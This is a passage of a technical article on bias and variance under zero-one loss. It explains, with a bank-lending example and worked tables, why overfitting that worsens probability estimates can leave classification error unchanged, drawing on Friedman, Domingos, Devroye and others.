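# Does overfitting hurt classification as much as regression? Bias and variance under zero-one loss

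## Overfitting, squared error and error rate

A model overfits when it follows the accidents of its training examples (measurement errors, wrong labels, coincidences of sampling) so closely that it predicts new cases worse than a model that fits them less closely. Textbooks usually teach the idea with regression, the prediction of a number, because a wiggly curve through noisy points makes the damage easy to see. But much of machine learning is classification, the prediction of a category, where people mostly count mistakes. Overfitting that makes a curve less accurate need not increase the number of mistakes.

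When a bank estimates an applicant's income for next year, it is solving a regression problem. Predicting whether the applicant will repay a loan is classification with two classes, which the bank can code as $y=1$ for repayment and $y=0$ for default. In both cases the bank has facts about the applicant, the input $x$, and a training set of past applicants whose outcomes it knows.

A loss measures how bad a prediction is. Regression usually uses squared loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted number and the true one, and its average is the mean squared error. Classification usually uses zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Under squared loss, a miss of 2,000 counts four times as much as a miss of 1,000. Zero-one loss depends only on whether the class is right, not on how narrow the decision was or how lucky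 a correct prediction was.

Even a bank that knew the exact probability $f(x)$ that an applicant with facts $x$ repays would make some errors. If $f(x)=0.8$, the best it can do is predict repayment for everyone with those facts, and it will be wrong for about one in five of them. The rule that always picks the most probable class is the Bayes classifier. Its error rate, the average of the smaller of $f(x)$ and $1-f(x)$ over all inputs, is the Bayes error. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the Bayes error.

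The true $f$ is unknown, so a learner has to estimate it. A plug-in classifier computes an estimate $\hat f(x)$ and predicts class 1 when the estimate reaches a threshold, usually 1/2. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, counts neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods among the many techniques that work this way. A threshold of 1/2 is appropriate when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If lending to a defaulter cost four times as much as turning away a reliable borrower, Friedman's formula would set the threshold for predicting repayment at 4/5.

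The plug-in recipe connects regression and classification. When $y$ is either 0 or 1, its average at a given $x$ is the probability of class 1, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) point out in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Estimating a class probability is therefore a regression problem, with all the usual sources of error. Classification adds a final step that keeps only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on.

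### Noise, bias and variance

A learned model is random because its training set is random. If the bank had opened a year later, it would have a different file of past applicants, and the same learning method would give a different $\hat f(x)$ for the same person. At each input, the estimate therefore has a distribution over the training sets the learner might have received, with a centre and a width.

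For squared loss those two facts are enough. Fix an input, write $f$ for the true average of $y$ there, $\hat f$ for the estimate from one training set, and $\bar f$ for the average of $\hat f$ over all training sets of the same size. Start with a single training set and a new outcome $y$. The prediction error splits as $y-\hat f=(y-f)+(f-\hat f)$. Square it and average over $y$. The cross term vanishes, because $y-f$ averages to zero and $\hat f$ does not depend on the new outcome, which leaves

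$$E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y)+(f-\hat f)^2 .$$

Now average over training sets and play the same trick with $\hat f-f=(\hat f-\bar f)+(\bar f-f)$. The cross term vanishes again, this time because $\hat f-\bar f$ averages to zero by construction:

$$E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=(\bar f-f)^2+E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big].$$

The expected squared loss is noise plus squared bias plus variance. Noise is the scatter of the outcome, which no learner can remove; for a 0/1 label it equals $f(1-f)$, or 0.16 when $f=0.8$. Bias is the distance from the average estimate to the truth, and variance measures how much estimates scatter around their average. Geman and colleagues, who brought this decomposition into machine learning, call the squared term "bias", as do some later authors.

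An overfitted model has high variance. Geman and colleagues give the extreme case of joining the dots between noisy observations of a smooth curve. At each observed input, the estimate is right on average over repeated samples, so its bias there is zero, but it has the full variance of the noise. At the opposite extreme, a curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance and, most likely, a large bias. Curth (2024) shows in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that if fresh outcomes are drawn at the same inputs, any model that passes through every training point has an expected squared error of exactly twice the noise variance. Half comes from the noise it memorised and half from the noise in the new outcome. At new inputs, the error can be higher or lower, depending on how the model behaves between training points.

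Geman and colleagues also measured the effect in a network, giving one of the founding examples of overfitting on a recognition task. They took 1,200 handwritten digits from twelve people, flipped each pixel with probability 0.2, and trained a network with four hidden units separately on many sets of 200 digits. Error on digits outside the training sets was lowest after about 100 training steps. With further training, the fit to the training digits kept improving and bias fell, but variance rose and total error grew. Although the task was classification, the curves plot squared error on the network's ten numerical outputs. The paper gives only a rough conversion to error rate, alongside its nearest-neighbour results on the same digits: squared errors of 1 and 2 correspond to about 20% and 40% wrong answers.

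The decomposition is an identity that holds for any estimator, but the bias-variance trade-off, in which more flexible learners have lower bias and higher variance, is only a tendency. Curth gives a simple case where it fails. A $k$-nearest-neighbour estimator averages the outcomes of the $k$ training examples closest to the new input, so a smaller $k$ gives a more flexible fit. With 100 simulated training points and five input variables, raising $k$ from 1 to about 10 lowered both bias and variance on new inputs. The single nearest neighbour can be far from the new input, and averaging several neighbours on different sides of it may give a more accurate estimate.

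### Three things people call overfitting

Part of the confusion about whether overfitting "hurts" comes from the word having more than one meaning. It commonly means that a model does better on its training data than on new data. Curth traces this use to Efron and Tibshirani, who in 1997 defined the amount of overfitting as prediction error minus training error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this difference the generalization gap and measure prediction error over the whole population. A test score only estimates that population error, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that noise in the test set or repeated use of it can blur the difference. There is also no agreed size at which a gap becomes overfitting. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) attributes some of the students' misconceptions to teaching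 that treats overfitting as a yes-or-no condition when it is a matter of degree.

The gap between training and test error is a poor measure of the harm from overfitting. A classifier that gets 0% of training cases and 5% of new cases wrong has a wider gap than one that gets 10% and 11% wrong, but it makes fewer mistakes on new cases.

People also say that a learner overfits when it is more complex, or has trained for longer, than the setting that scores best on new data. Geman's network after step 100 is overfitted in this way. Overfitting in this sense does mean worse performance on new data, but it can only be judged against other models, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that the term applies only where the candidate models differ in complexity. It also depends on the choice of loss, since the setting with the lowest squared error need not be the one with the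 fewest mistakes. Test error may also change direction more than once as complexity increases. In 1992 Geman and colleagues expected the flexibility of larger networks to increase their variance. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, pointed instead to networks whose test error keeps falling as they get wider. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the now standard pattern, in which test error falls, rises towards the point where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again.

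Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman treat it as overfitting in their textbook and warn that a model with no training errors will usually do badly on new cases. Curth objects that this conflates a fact about the training data with a claim about new data. Interpolation that does little or no harm is usually called "benign overfitting", but Curth prefers "benign interpolation" because the usual name makes no sense on this view.

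A plug-in classifier makes no training mistakes once every estimate is on the correct side of 1/2. For example, it could estimate 0.55 for every repaid loan and 0.45 for every default. Its squared loss on the training set reaches zero only when every estimate equals its label, 0 or 1. The training error rate can therefore reach zero well before the estimates match the labels.

A classifier can also be badly overfitted in one sense and not at all in another. Suppose chance flips one label in ten, so that the Bayes error is 10%. An interpolating classifier makes no training mistakes but cannot beat 10% error on new cases, so its gap is at least ten percentage points however much data it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this to show that no useful bound on the gap can exist for such models. But the argument doesn't rule out an error of exactly 10% on new cases, the lowest any classifier can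 achieve. An interpolating classifier with that error would have a large gap but make no avoidable mistakes.

### What the error rate registers

When a learner fits noise and its numerical outputs get worse, how much worse does its error rate get? Worse outputs mean a larger average of $(\hat f-f)^2$, the squared estimation error, and a worse error rate means a larger excess error. Both quantities are zero for a learner that recovers $f$ exactly, so we can ask whether they rise together.

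In one example, five training sets give estimates of 0.55, 0.95, 0.65, 1.0 and 0.60 for the earlier applicant, whose true repayment probability is 0.8. The average estimate is 0.75, so the squared bias is only 0.0025, and nearly all of the mean squared estimation error of 0.0375 is variance. But all five estimates are above 1/2, so all five classifiers predict repayment, as the Bayes classifier does, and the error rate for such applicants is 0.20, the Bayes error. The noise in the estimates doesn't change the bank's decisions, though it would cost the bank money if it used the estimates to set interest rates.

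If the 0.55 estimate drops to 0.45 and the others stay the same, the squared estimation error rises to 0.0495. The fifth classifier then predicts default, which is wrong for 80% of these applicants, so the average error rate becomes $(4\times0.20+0.80)/5=0.32$.

| Five estimates of a true 0.8 | Squared bias | Variance | Squared estimation error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.95, 0.65, 1.0, 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.0350 | 0.0375 | 0.20 |
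| 0.45, 0.95, 0.65, 1.0, 0.60 | 0.0049 | 0.0446 | 0.0495 | 0.32 |
| 0.55 every time | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.20 |

A shift of 0.1 in one estimate raised the squared estimation error by about a third and the error rate by 60%. Squared loss on actual outcomes, which includes the noise of 0.16, would rise only 6%, from 0.1975 to 0.2095, and the bank might not notice. In the last row, five identical estimates of 0.55 have the largest squared error in the table but still reach the Bayes error, because their distance from 0.8 does not matter as long as they stay above 1/2. Ranking the three rows by squared error therefore does not predict their ranking by error rate.

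Classification error depends on how often the estimate falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold, and bias and variance affect that jointly. Friedman, and Domingos in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that bias and variance no longer simply add up under zero-one loss. Friedman concluded that low variance matters most for a classifier. Domingos concluded that classification tolerates variance much better than regression does, because variance lowers the error on inputs where the learner's usual prediction is wrong.

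## How bias and variance act on a single decision

Friedman analyzes one input at a time. At a given input, the Bayes classifier always makes the same decision, while the learned classifier's decision can change with the training set. The excess error depends on how often the two disagree.

### From the estimate to the error rate

Suppose there are two classes and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If the learned decision $\hat y$ matches the Bayes decision $y_B$, the chance of a mistake is the smaller of $f$ and $1-f$. If it doesn't match, the chance is the larger of the two. The gap between them is $|2f-1|$. An applicant with $f=0.9$ defaults 10% of the time, so predicting default is wrong 90% of the time, and the gap is 0.8. Averaging over training sets gives

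$$\Pr(\hat y\neq y)=\min(f,1-f)+|2f-1|\,\Pr(\hat y\neq y_B).$$

The first term is the Bayes error at this input and the second is the excess error. This step is exact. In the earlier example with $f=0.8$, one classifier in five predicted default, so the excess is $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, which is the difference between 0.32 and 0.20.

The factor $|2f-1|$ depends only on the problem, so no learner can change it. It is 0.8 for the applicant with $f=0.9$ but only 0.1 for one with $f=0.55$, where the bank loses little by deciding the wrong way because the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

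The learner affects the error only through $\Pr(\hat y\neq y_B)$, which Friedman calls the boundary error. This is the probability that $\hat f$ falls on the opposite side of 1/2 from $f$. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, simplifies this by using the estimated probability of the Bayes class, so that the boundary error is always the probability that the estimate falls below 1/2. The mean and variance of $\hat f$ determine the squared error but not the boundary error, because two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different areas beyond 1/2.

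To get a formula in terms of the mean and variance anyway, Friedman assumes that $\hat f$ follows a normal distribution. The reason is that many methods compute their estimates by some kind of averaging, and averages tend to be roughly normal. Write $\bar f$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For $f>1/2$, the estimate is on the wrong side when $\hat f<1/2$, which has probability $\Phi\big((1/2-\bar f)/\sigma\big)$. For $f<1/2$ the same argument gives $\Phi\big((\bar f-1/2)/\sigma\big)$. Friedman joins the two cases by defining the boundary bias

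$$b=\operatorname{sign}(1/2-f)\,(\bar f-1/2),$$

which is negative when the average estimate is on the same side of 1/2 as the truth and positive when it is on the other side. Then

$$\text{excess error}=|2f-1|\;\Phi(b/\sigma).$$

This formula does not contain the ordinary bias, the distance between $\bar f$ and $f$. The true probability $f$ only determines which side of 1/2 is correct and how much a wrong decision raises the chance of error.

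### Variance can raise the error or lower it

As $\sigma$ grows, $b/\sigma$ moves towards zero and $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ moves towards 1/2. If $b$ is negative, $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ starts below 1/2 and rises, so variance increases the error. If $b$ is positive, $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ starts above 1/2 and falls, so variance reduces the error. In both cases a very noisy learner's decision is close to a coin toss, and its excess error is close to $|2f-1|/2$, which is 0.4 for the applicant with $f=0.9$.

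Five combinations of mean and standard deviation for this applicant show how differently the two losses behave:

| Average estimate | Standard deviation | Boundary bias | Chance of the wrong decision | Excess error | Squared estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.0925 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.16 |
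| 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.599 | 0.479 | 0.41 |

When the average estimate is 0.6, halving the standard deviation cuts the excess error by a factor of seven but barely changes the squared error, which is nearly all squared bias. When the average is 0.4, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the squared error much larger but lowers the error rate, because more of the estimates land above 1/2 by chance. That noisy learner still has a higher error rate than any learner in the table whose average estimate is above 1/2.

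An overfitted learner typically has little bias and a lot of variance, like the one with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.4. That learner is right on average but still makes the wrong decision for 16% of training sets. Variance adds almost no excess error while the standard deviation is small compared with the distance from the mean to the threshold, but beyond that the excess error rises quickly. With the mean at 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01 and an excess error of about 0.00003. At a standard deviation of 0.2 the figures are 0.04 and 0.018, and at 0.4 they are 0.16 and 0.127.

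Overfitting can therefore still hurt classification under this formula. Wherever boundary bias is negative, variance is the only source of excess error, and Friedman advises reducing it. Domingos's more relaxed view of variance relies on the inputs where boundary bias is positive and variance reduces error. The two conclusions are compatible, and which one matters more for a given learner depends on how many inputs of each kind it has.

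### Why heavy smoothing can suit a classifier

If the average estimate only has to be on the right side of 1/2, a learner can accept a large bias in exchange for a small variance. Friedman describes a common kind of bias, which he calls over-smoothing, as a pull towards $\bar y$, the average label in the training set:

$$\bar f=(1-\alpha)f+\alpha\bar y,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no smoothing) to 1 (the same estimate for everyone). If the training set has equal numbers of both classes, $\bar y=1/2$ and the distance from the threshold shrinks from $|f-1/2|$ to $(1-\alpha)|f-1/2|$. It never changes sign, so boundary bias stays negative for every $\alpha$ below 1.

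Smoothing with $\alpha=0.75$ lowers the average estimate for the applicant with $f=0.9$ to 0.6. If the spread shrinks in the same proportion as the distance to the threshold, from 0.4 to 0.1, the ratio $b/\sigma$ is unchanged and the excess error stays at 0.127. If the spread shrinks to 0.05, because the smoother estimate draws on many more training examples, the excess error falls to 0.018. Smoothing therefore improves classification when it reduces the spread by a larger proportion than the distance to the threshold. Under squared loss the same smoothing adds 0.09 of squared bias, which limits how much smoothing is useful in regression.

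The argument weakens when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose three quarters of past applicants repaid, so that $\bar y=0.75$, and consider an applicant with $f=0.1$. The same smoothing moves the average estimate to $0.025+0.5625=0.5875$, which is on the wrong side of 1/2. Boundary bias is now positive, and reducing the variance makes the bank wrong more often. Friedman's remedy is to add a constant to every estimate before comparing it with 1/2, which is the same as moving the threshold. If $\alpha$ were the same for every applicant, the right threshold for the smoothed estimates would be $(1-\alpha)/2+\alpha\bar y$, or 0.6875 here. In practice $\alpha$ is unknown and varies between applicants, so Friedman recommends choosing the constant by cross-validation, trying several values on data held out from training.

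Nearest-neighbour methods over-smooth in this way when they average many neighbours. In Friedman's simulations, the number of neighbours that gave the lowest error rate was often far larger than the number that gave the lowest squared error. But Domingos's tests on real data mostly did not support the advice to use very many neighbours.

### Naive Bayes

The naive Bayes classifier is the best-known method that estimates probabilities badly but makes good decisions. For each class, it multiplies the share of training examples in that class by the separate probability of each of the applicant's attributes within the class. It then predicts the class with the larger product. This is exactly right if the attributes are independent within each class, but they seldom are. For example, applicants with high salaries tend to have expensive homes, and naive Bayes counts the salary and the home as two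 separate pieces of evidence.

Friedman argues that the resulting bias usually makes the estimate of $f$ too smooth, because multiplying one-variable distributions together produces a joint distribution that is more spread out than the true one. The variance can be low because the method estimates distributions of only one variable at a time. Under the formula, low variance combined with boundary bias that is negative over most inputs gives a low classification error.

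That can't be the whole explanation, because counting evidence twice can also push estimates away from 1/2. Suppose the classes are equally common and one fact favours repayment by 4 to 1, so the true probability of repayment is 0.8. If the bank's file records this fact in two columns, naive Bayes multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and gives 0.94. The decision is still right, and more copies of the column would never change it. Double counting leads to a wrong decision only when other evidence favours the opposite class. If a fact recorded twice favours repayment by 2 to 1 and an independent fact favours default by 3 to 1, the true odds of repayment are 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4. Naive Bayes gets 4 to 3, or 0.57, so the bank wrongly approves the loan. The added probability of error, $|2f-1|$, is only 0.2 here, although enough repeated evidence can cause worse mistakes.

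*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) shows that naive Bayes gives the best possible probabilities only if its independence assumption holds, but can give the best possible decisions even when the assumption is badly wrong. Domingos and Pazzani calculated that the conditions under which it is optimal for squared loss are a vanishingly small fraction of those under which it is optimal for zero-one loss. This is because an exactly correct probability has to satisfy an equation, while the correct class only requires an inequality to hold.

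Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with three more elaborate learners on 28 data sets, training on a random two thirds of each and testing on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. Naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 79.1%, against 77.2% for the decision-tree program C4.5, 77.6% for the nearest-neighbour-style program PEBLS and 76.2% for the rule learner CN2. It beat C4.5 on 19 data sets and lost on 9. They measured the dependence between pairs of attributes and concluded that a lack of dependence did not explain the good results. But naive Bayes did much worse than C4.5 on some data sets, including a set of chess endgames where it was right 88.0% of the time and C4.5 99.2%. This would be expected if its average estimate were on the wrong side of the decision threshold for many positions, because low variance does not help there.

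### Averaging many models

A popular way to reduce variance is to train many models and average their estimates. Bagging does this by training each model on a random resample of the same training set. In the ideal case, where each model has its own independent training set, averaging $m$ models leaves $\bar f$ unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt m$.

In the table above, averaging four models with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and the excess error from 0.127 to 0.018. Averaging sixteen models with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. The squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.26, but the excess error rises from 0.479 to 0.673. As more models are averaged, $\sigma$ goes to zero. The excess error then vanishes wherever boundary bias is negative. Wherever boundary bias is positive, the wrong decision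 becomes certain and the excess error reaches its maximum of $|2f-1|$. For the applicant with $f=0.9$ and an average estimate of 0.4, the classifier would then be wrong 90% of the time.

Averaging therefore always reduces squared error, but it reduces the error rate only if enough inputs have negative boundary bias. Bagging also doesn't remove all the variance in practice, because its resamples all come from one training set. The average of its models still varies from one training set to another, so some boundary error remains even at inputs where the average estimate is on the right side.

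Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, studied how expected loss changes as models are added to an ensemble one at a time. For a convex loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy, adding a model never increases the expected loss. For zero-one loss, which is not convex, they proved that, under some regularity conditions and once the ensemble is large enough, each added model lowers the expected error on cases that the average of infinitely many models gets right. Under the same conditions, with two classes, each added model raises the expected error on cases that this average gets wrong. They judge correctness by the actual label, whereas Friedman uses the Bayes decision, but the pattern is the same.

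They also showed the effect in a small neural network that classifies skin images as melanomas or harmless growths. Each member of the group was the same trained network with a different random half of the units in its final layers switched off. As the group grew, accuracy rose on the images that the full group's average classified correctly and fell on the others. These changes roughly offset each other, so accuracy over all 443 test images had no clear trend. Cross-entropy improved on both sets of images.

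The regularity conditions matter when models cast votes instead of averaging probabilities. If each voter is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adding a fourth voter and counting ties as errors raises this to 5.2%. Condorcet noticed this problem with even-sized juries in 1785. Mattei and Garreau show that letting voters abstain, which makes ties possible for odd numbers too, restores steady improvement as large groups grow.

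### How far the assumptions matter

The normal distribution is the easiest assumption to check. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier estimates a new applicant's chance of repaying as the share of $k$ past applicants who repaid, and each of them had the same 0.9 chance as the new one. With $k=1$ the estimate is always 0 or 1, which is far from normal, yet the exact chance of a wrong decision is 10% and the normal formula gives 9.1%. With $k=3$ the exact chance is 2.8% and the formula gives 1.0%, an error that is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Closer to the threshold, with $f=0.6$ and $k=9$, the exact chance is 26.7% and the formula gives 27.0%.

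A normal distribution also allows estimates below 0 or above 1. With mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.4, about 40% of them are above 1. Some methods, such as a straight line fitted to 0/1 labels, produce such values. Replacing every estimate above 1 by 1 and every estimate below 0 by 0 would cut the squared error from 0.16 to about 0.08, but it would not change any decision, because no estimate would cross 1/2.

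Skewed estimates cause a more serious problem. Suppose $f=0.9$ and the learner's estimate is 0.45 for 60% of training sets and 0.95 for the other 40%. The average is 0.65, so boundary bias is negative, and the normal formula gives a 27% chance of the wrong decision, but the real chance is 60%. For cases like this, Friedman says to define boundary bias with the median, which here is 0.45, on the wrong side of 0.5. *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021) reaches a similar result in a model of where the learned boundary lies between two classes. In that model, the harm from bias depends on the boundary's median position, and the harm from variance grows as the mean and median move apart. With skewed estimates, the way models are combined can also change the decision. In the example, averaging the probabilities of many models gives 0.65 and the right decision,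 while a majority vote gives the wrong one.

Friedman's practical advice depends heavily on the threshold being 1/2. The bank's threshold is 4/5 if lending to a defaulter costs four times as much as refusing a reliable borrower. Taking the cost of refusing a reliable borrower as 1, the expected cost for the applicant with $f=0.9$ is 0.9 if the bank refuses and 0.4 if it lends, so refusing costs an extra 0.5. At a threshold of 1/2, the heavily smoothed learner (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.1) and the noisy unbiased one (mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.4) did equally well. At 0.8, the smoothed learner refuses the loan for 98% of training sets, at an average extra cost of 0.49, and the noisy one refuses it for 40%, at an average extra cost of 0.20. Smoothing towards 1/2 is safe only if the decision threshold is also 1/2. Otherwise, the bank has to move its threshold to match the smoothing or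 take ordinary bias into account again.

The rule that variance helps when the average is on the wrong side also depends on there being only two classes, because any prediction other than the wrong class is then the right one. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, gives a three-class example in which the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and two learners both predict the second class for half of all training sets. A learner that always predicted the second class would be wrong 60% of the time. The first of James's learners predicts the best class for 40% of training sets and the worst for 10%, and its error rate is 59%. The other has these two figures swapped, and its error rate is 71%. The two learners are equally variable, but variance lowers the first one's error slightly and raises the other's much more, because their remaining predictions fall on different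 classes. Domingos draws the related conclusion that classifiers tolerate less variance as the number of classes grows. Mattei and Garreau's theorem is similarly limited with more than two classes, where it only guarantees that a growing group gets worse when the true class has the lowest average score.

Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, took a different approach and looked for terms missing from the usual formula for squared loss. That formula treats the truth as fixed. If the truth $F$ is uncertain as well as the estimate $\hat F$, then

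$$E\big[(F-\hat F)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(F)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat F)+(E F-E\hat F)^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,\hat F),$$

and the last term, the covariance, measures how far the estimate and the truth move together. Wolpert derives several corrections of this kind, suggests that one of them can help explain Friedman's result, and prefers to speak of a trade-off between bias, variance and covariance. There is a resemblance, since boundary bias is also a product of something about the truth (which side of 1/2 it is on) and something about the learner (where its average lies). But Friedman's formula doesn't need the correction. It holds $f$ fixed at each input, where the covariance is zero, and bias and variance interact there because of the threshold.

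Wolpert also points out that, under zero-one loss, the error rates of two classifiers differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, whatever the true labels are. If an overfitted classifier and a smoother one give different answers for 3% of applicants, their error rates differ by at most three percentage points, even if their predicted probabilities are far apart for everyone else.

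## How far error in the probabilities can raise the error rate

The excess error at one input is $|2f-1|$ if the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier there, and zero if it agrees. Averaging this over a random applicant $X$ gives the excess error of a trained classifier on the whole population:

$$\text{excess error}=2\,E\big[\,|f(X)-\tfrac12|\;\mathbf 1\{\hat y(X)\neq y_B(X)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. A bank that knew how far its estimates typically lie from $f$ could put a ceiling on this number without knowing which decisions are wrong.

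### The plug-in bound

Suppose the two decisions differ for some applicant. Then $f$ and $\hat f$ lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so the distance between them is at least the distance from $f$ to the threshold: $|\hat f-f|\ge|f-\tfrac12|$. Put the larger quantity into the formula and drop the indicator, which can only raise the average. This gives

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;2\,E|\hat f(X)-f(X)|\;\le\;2\sqrt{E\big[(\hat f(X)-f(X))^2\big]}.$$

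The second step holds because the mean absolute error never exceeds the root mean squared error. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi give this proof in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996) and trace the result back to the 1960s.

If a learner's probability estimates converge to the truth, its error rate converges to the Bayes error. This can happen even with learners that fit every training label. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov, 2022) constructs estimators that pass through all the training points and still reach the best possible convergence rate in squared error, so the plug-in classifiers based on them approach the Bayes error.

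The bound is numerically weak. If the mean squared estimation error is 0.01, a typical miss of 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.20. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.01, the bank would need a mean squared estimation error of 0.000025.

The excess error can reach the bound, but it can also be far below it. If every applicant has $f=0.55$ and every estimate is just below 0.5, the squared estimation error is about 0.0025, and the bound, which is twice its square root, is about 0.10. The bank predicts default for everyone and is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, so the excess error is also 0.10. If every applicant instead has $f=0.95$ and every estimate is 0.55, the squared error is 0.16, which is 64 times as large. The bound rises to 0.80, but the excess error is zero.

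More data does not always close this gap. Devroye and colleagues analyse a classifier that averages all the training labels, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve of fixed width. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, equally common and one width apart, and one is always in class 1 and the other always in class 0. The estimated probabilities of class 1 converge to 0.62 and 0.38 instead of the true 1 and 0, because each estimate always gives some weight to labels from the other input. The plug-in bound converges to 0.76, while the error rate goes to zero.

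### Easier for any one problem

Devroye and colleagues head one of their sections "Classification Is Easier Than Regression Function Estimation". Their theorem takes any population and any learner whose mean squared estimation error goes to zero as the training set grows, and concludes that

$$\frac{\text{excess error}}{\sqrt{\text{mean squared estimation error}}}\;\to\;0 .$$

The plug-in bound only keeps this ratio at or below 2. To prove the stronger result, choose a small distance $\varepsilon$ and split the applicants into two groups. For applicants whose $f$ is further than $\varepsilon$ from 1/2, a wrong decision requires a miss of more than $\varepsilon$, and such misses become rare as the estimates converge. Applicants within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2 are few if $\varepsilon$ is small. (Those with $f$ exactly 1/2 don't count, since either decision is equally good for them.)

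To see the ratio shrink, let $f(x)=\tfrac12+x$, with $x$ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2. Suppose the estimate equals $f(x)$ except when $x$ is below some cut-off $\delta$, where the estimate is just under 1/2.

| Cut-off $\delta$ | Excess error | Root mean squared estimation error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00082 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.08 |

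The mean absolute error is exactly half the excess error in every row, so the theorem does not extend to absolute error. Devroye and colleagues leave the proof as an exercise.

The comparison is also with the root of the mean squared error, not the mean squared error itself. In the first row the mean squared error is only 0.00067, far below the excess error of 0.02. A stronger result holds when the Bayes error is zero. Then $f$ is always 0 or 1, so the estimate must be off by at least 1/2 to cause a wrong decision, which makes the squared error at least 1/4. The error rate is therefore at most four times the mean squared estimation error.

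The condition that matters for overfitting is that the estimates converge, and a learner that keeps memorising noise as data grow does not meet it. If every applicant has $f=0.9$, the single-nearest-neighbour classifier makes the wrong decision 10% of the time however many past applicants the bank has. Its squared estimation error stays at 0.09 and its excess error at $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, so the ratio of excess error to the square root of the squared error stays at about 0.27.

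The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Devroye and colleagues write that the ratio "cannot be universally bounded", and it can approach zero arbitrarily slowly if enough applicants have $f$ very close to 1/2.

### No easier in the worst case

*Minimax Nonparametric Classification* (Yang, 1999) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Yang studied minimax rates, which describe how fast the worst-case error over a set of possible functions $f$ shrinks with training-set size $n$, when the learner for each $n$ is chosen to make that worst case as small as possible. For many standard sets, including functions with limited steepness and functions with a limited total amount of rise and fall, Yang proved that the worst-case excess error shrinks only as fast as the square root of the worst-case squared estimation error.

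Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, give the rate for smooth functions. If $f$ depends on $d$ variables and has smoothness $s$ (roughly, its number of derivatives), the error in the estimated probabilities and the excess error both shrink as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. With two derivatives and four variables, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the excess error takes sixteen times as much data.

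Devroye and colleagues fix $f$ and let $n$ grow, while Yang lets the hardest $f$ change with $n$. Suppose the bank has 100 past applicants identical to the new one and estimates $f$ by the share who repaid. If $f=0.55$, the standard error is 0.05 and the share falls below 1/2 about 16% of the time, so the excess error is $0.10\times0.16=0.016$. With 10,000 past applicants, the standard error is 0.005. If $f$ is still 0.55, the chance of a wrong decision is now below $10^{-20}$. But if $f$ is 0.505, that chance is 16% again and the excess error is 0.0016, so both the excess error and the standard error are a tenth of what they were with 100 applicants.

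For any fixed $f$ other than 1/2, the excess error therefore becomes negligible relative to the standard error as the sample grows. But at every sample size there is some $f$ for which it is still about a third of the standard error. Yang's proof uses functions of this kind, with many small bumps that are too low to tell from $n$ examples which way each one points. In Yang's terms, the ratio of excess error to standard error goes to zero for each $f$ but not uniformly over the set.

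Suppose $f$ depends on income alone and never falls as income rises. Such functions are an exception. They are as hard to estimate as functions with limited total rise and fall, but much easier to classify with, because $f$ crosses 1/2 at only one income and the bank only has to locate that point. Yang concludes that the difficulty of classification depends mostly on how freely $f$ can vary near 1/2.

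### The low-noise condition

Mammen and Tsybakov introduced an assumption in 1999 that limits how many inputs lie close to the threshold, and Tsybakov refined it in 2004. This low-noise condition requires constants $C$ and $a$ such that

$$\Pr\big(0<|f(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C\,t^{a}\quad\text{for every }t>0 .$$

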